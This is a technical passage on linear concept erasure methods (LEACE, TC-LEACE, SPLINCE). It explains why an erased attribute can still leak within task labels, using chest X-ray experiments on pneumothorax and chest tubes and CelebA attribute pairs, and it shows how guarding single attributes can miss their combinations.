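Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first two terms come from differences within the task labels, and the last comes from the association between task and concept. LEACE sets the total to zero, but not each part. In the first coordinate of the example, with Z coded as 0 or 1, the covariance within each diagnosis is −0.192 after LEACE, and the last term is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.192. The two cancel, but the concept still leaks within each diagnosis. If more of the task signal μ₁ − μ₀ survives, the covariance within diagnoses has to be larger in magnitude to cancel the last term.

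A representation can be guarded overall but exposed among inputs with the same task label even when the task and concept are not associated. In the nursing example from the section on equal scores, γ was zero, but scores still differed between women and men in the same job. These differences cancelled overall, so LEACE would have changed nothing. More generally, LEACE removes only one direction for a yes-or-no concept. If the covariances c₀ and c₁ point in different directions, at least one of them will partly remain.

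The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. Suppose the erased representation is fully independent of the tube, and some score computed from it depends on the tube only through the diagnosis. The argument above then applies to the average of every bounded function of that score, so the score has the same distribution with and without a collapsed lung and carries no information about the diagnosis. When the labels are associated, even a perfect eraser of the kind Akbari and colleagues aim for leaves conditional leakage unless it also removes the information needed for the task.

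### Which patients pay for overall guardedness

The offset also makes the task harder for linear predictors. In the original representation, patients with and without a collapsed lung are 2 apart in the first coordinate. After LEACE, they are still 2 apart among patients with a tube and among those without. But a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube is only 0.8 above a patient with neither (0.4 against −0.4), while a patient with only a collapsed lung is 3.2 above a patient with only a tube.

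In general, if the distance is d within each group, guardedness changes it to (1 − γ)d for pairs that follow the association and (1 + γ)d for pairs that go against it. Pairs that follow the association are always more common. In the example, they make up 64% of all pairs of a collapsed and an uncollapsed lung, and pairs that go against it make up 4%.

Real scores are noisy, so smaller distances lead to more mistakes. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, a distance of 2 gives the right order 92% of the time, and a distance of 0.8 gives it 71% of the time. The AUROC for the diagnosis drops from 0.92 to about 0.79. He and colleagues showed how a hospital can use this calculation to forecast the drop before it erases anything, based only on how well a linear score works on the original representations within each group.

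### An eraser that works within task labels

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the term from the association. It is LEACE applied to a concept with two positions, one for each task label. Each position holds Z minus its average among inputs with that label, and is zero for all other inputs. TC-LEACE therefore has LEACE's guarantee of the smallest average squared change and removes at most two directions.

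Fitting the map requires data with both labels. Afterward, the hospital applies the same map to every X-ray, including new ones without a diagnosis. A separate LEACE map for each diagnosis would also equalize the means, but the hospital would need to know or predict the diagnosis of each new X-ray to choose the map.

On the fitting data, the remaining covariance with the concept is

Cov(X′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(X′, W)

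where X′ is the erased representation. This is what the covariance would be if X′ told us nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE controls only averages, though, so a nonlinear attacker may still find the tube within a diagnosis.

### Chest tubes in X-rays from Dunedin

He and colleagues tested both erasers on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the hidden concept was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had invasive treatment. Experts had marked both directly on the images. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. About 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, against 11% of images without a tube, which makes γ about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886.

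The main encoder was RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays but, according to its documentation, not on the ones used here. The attacker might be another hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes and wants to infer the same for other patients. Each attack used logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. Neither the eraser nor the attacker had used data from the test patients. To measure conditional leakage, they gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it. The resulting *conditional AUROC* is 0.5 if the representation adds no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

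| AUROC | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an audit of the whole population would find nothing wrong, because a linear probe gets exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and the attack without the diagnosis reaches 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Among inputs with the same diagnosis, however, the attacker still reaches 0.771, far above the 0.578 that He and colleagues had set as the upper limit of chance results.

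This limited protection came with a large drop in the linear pneumothorax classifier's performance, and 73% of the drop came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without. Before erasure, the classifier ranked a treated pneumothorax above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube about 95% of the time, but after LEACE it did so only 61% of the time. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the overall drop with almost the same conditional leakage, so most of the drop under LEACE came from protecting only against guesses about the tube that can already be made from the diagnosis.

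Shortcut learning may explain some, but not all, of the gain from keeping the association. Pneumothorax classifiers are known to use tubes as a shortcut, recognizing the treatment instead of the disease, so an eraser that preserves the shortcut would score well on this test. But even on images without any tube, the linear classifier's AUROC was higher after TC-LEACE (0.854) than after LEACE (0.808).

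Neural networks could still detect pneumothorax after LEACE, with a loss of only 0.021. They could still find the tube after either eraser, as expected from the previous section.

The logistic attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606), although TC-LEACE is the eraser meant to stop it. This is probably due to sampling error. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to fit the eraser in each round. With so few examples and 768 coordinates, the formula from the previous section gives a remaining difference of nearly 2.8 standard deviations. An attacker with even fewer such images can find only a small part of that difference, but enough to affect the results.

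To separate this error from the conflict itself, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images that they released. After LEACE, the logistic attacker then reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it was at chance, with 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leak predicted by the theorem thus exists but is small in this dataset, and most of the 0.771 comes from nonlinear attacks.

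Two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. He and colleagues also tried an existing method for medical images that subtracts the average effect of a protected attribute from every image, using that image's own label. This made the tube easier to detect. With BiomedCLIP, a neural network's conditional AUROC for the tube rose from 0.803 on the original representations to 0.946. EleutherAI had seen the same danger in its label-based version of LEACE.

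All of this rests on one pair of labels from one hospital, and the smallest of the four groups is tiny.

### Faces, and a hypothesis that failed

The 85 pairs of CelebA attributes offer a broader test because their associations range from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained.

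Most of that is nonlinear, but the linear part behaves as the theorem predicts. For the encoder CLIP, a logistic attacker who knew the task label reached an AUROC of 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. The choice of audit mattered much less than in the hospital. The AUROC without the task label exceeded the conditional AUROC by only about 0.003 on average, because most pairs are weakly associated.

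The forecast, calculated from the original representations, predicted with an average error of about 0.003 how much a linear classifier would lose on comparisons across groups. It accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation among pairs.

Before the main experiment, He and colleagues had also predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss without increasing conditional leakage. Leakage did not increase, and the loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. However, correcting for twelve tests raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109, so the reduction was not statistically significant and the hypothesis failed by their own rule.

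TC-LEACE helped most where the association was strongest, which fits the theory but isn't visible in the averages. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. These comparisons were not part of the formal test, but they suggest that a custodian should measure the association first and use TC-LEACE only if it is strong.

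### Preserving the task's covariance

A year earlier, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, had tried to protect the task without giving up overall guardedness. Their eraser, SPLINCE, meets two conditions:

Cov(X′, Z) = 0 and Cov(X′, W) = Cov(X, W)

SPLINCE makes the representation's covariance with the concept zero, which is the usual test for linear guardedness, and keeps its covariance with the task label exactly as it was. A map can meet both conditions unless the original covariances with the task and the concept point in the same direction. Among the maps that do, SPLINCE changes the representation least.

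In the example with 100 X-rays, the gap between the average first coordinates for collapsed and other lungs shrinks from 2 to 1.28 under LEACE. SPLINCE restores it to 2 by dividing LEACE's output by 0.64, and puts 0.6 times the result in the second coordinate:

| Group | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | (0.4, 0) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |
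| No collapse, tube | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5) |
| No collapse, no tube | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.625, −0.375) |

The restored gap helps when we cannot retrain the classifier. If later layers of a language model rely on task information along certain directions and at a certain scale, LEACE may disturb that information more than necessary. SPLINCE can also help when we retrain a classifier with a penalty on large weights, because the classifier can use a stronger signal with smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on occupation biographies, toxic comments and Llama language models. Their experiments include Winobias, sentences that test whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They report that SPLINCE removes the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than earlier erasers.

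Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without such a penalty gains nothing from using SPLINCE instead of LEACE. Both erasers send the same directions to zero, so each output is a linear function of the other, and a retrained classifier can reach the same predictions from either. On the chest X-rays, the AUROCs of retrained linear classifiers and attackers differed by at most 0.009 between the two erasers.

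The conflict also arises with SPLINCE. In the table, patients with a collapsed lung still have different values with and without a tube. This follows from the covariance identity. SPLINCE keeps the whole difference between the task means, so when the labels are associated, the covariances within the task labels must offset all of it. In the first coordinate of the example, the covariance within each diagnosis is −0.3, compared with −0.192 after LEACE.

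### Leakage within task classes on four other datasets

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Mathieu Pont and Christoph Garth measured how large this leakage can be. They used four datasets in which the task label and the concept agreed for 88% to 95% of training examples. After erasure, they trained a separate linear probe for the concept in each task class and evaluated each test example with the probe for its true class. The figures below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for the concept's two values, so guessing gets 50%.

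| Task | Hidden concept | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 92.9% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 99.3% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Tweet addresses another user | Dialect | 80.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Comment is toxic | Comment mentions gender or sexual orientation | 75.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A single linear probe that did not use the task label stayed below 55% after either eraser on all four datasets. But among surgeons alone, or nurses alone, linear probes identified gender almost as well as without erasure. These linear leaks look much larger than the one in the chest X-rays. The difference in attacks may partly explain this, because a separate probe for each class can use different directions, while the logistic attacker on the X-rays had to use one direction for both diagnoses.

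The theorem guarantees only that some leakage remains on the fitting data, and the amount can vary. Pont and Garth also trained a small neural network to separate the task from the concept before applying LEACE. This step lowered the probes' balanced accuracy from 66.7% to 55.1% for toxic comments and from 86.2% to 80.4% for birds, but accuracy stayed at about 98% for surgeons and nurses.

The same step also improved accuracy on the task. On the bird photographs, a linear classifier trained after LEACE was right only 13.7% of the time in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, down from 56.5% before erasure. With the extra network, the figure was 74.5%. SPLINCE alone also gave 13.7%, as expected for a retrained linear classifier.

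### Hiding two attributes but not their combination

Leakage given a known label has a close relative that involves no task at all. Suppose we want to hide two attributes, A and B, which are independent and equally often −1 and +1. For example, A could be gender and B could be whether a person is over 40. Let the representation be their product:

X = AB

Then Cov(X, A) = E[A²B] = E[B] = 0, and likewise Cov(X, B) = 0, so the representation is linearly guarded against each attribute. It is also independent of each, because X is equally often −1 and +1 among women, among men, and in both age groups. But X is +1 whenever A and B agree and −1 whenever they differ. If X were a hiring score, women over 40 and men under 40 could get one score and everyone else the other, while the average scores by gender and by age were equal.

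Given X, knowing one attribute reveals the other, because B = AX. He et al. use the same construction, with a task label in place of one attribute, to show that a representation can be fully independent of a concept yet reveal it completely once the task label is known, even when task and concept are unrelated.

Applying LEACE to A and B separately, or to both at once, would change nothing because all the covariances are zero. If we instead treat the combination as a single concept with four classes, one for each pair of values, the class means of X are +1 and −1, so the representation fails the test and LEACE removes it.

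This remedy scales poorly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and guarding against all of them can require removing up to 1,023 directions, more than BERT's 768 coordinates. Guarding only against combinations of two attributes requires removing at most 55 directions, 10 for the attributes and 45 for their products, but a representation equal to the product of three attributes would still count as guarded. The groups also become too small to estimate their means. CelebA's 40 attributes have about a trillion possible combinations, far more than it has photographs.
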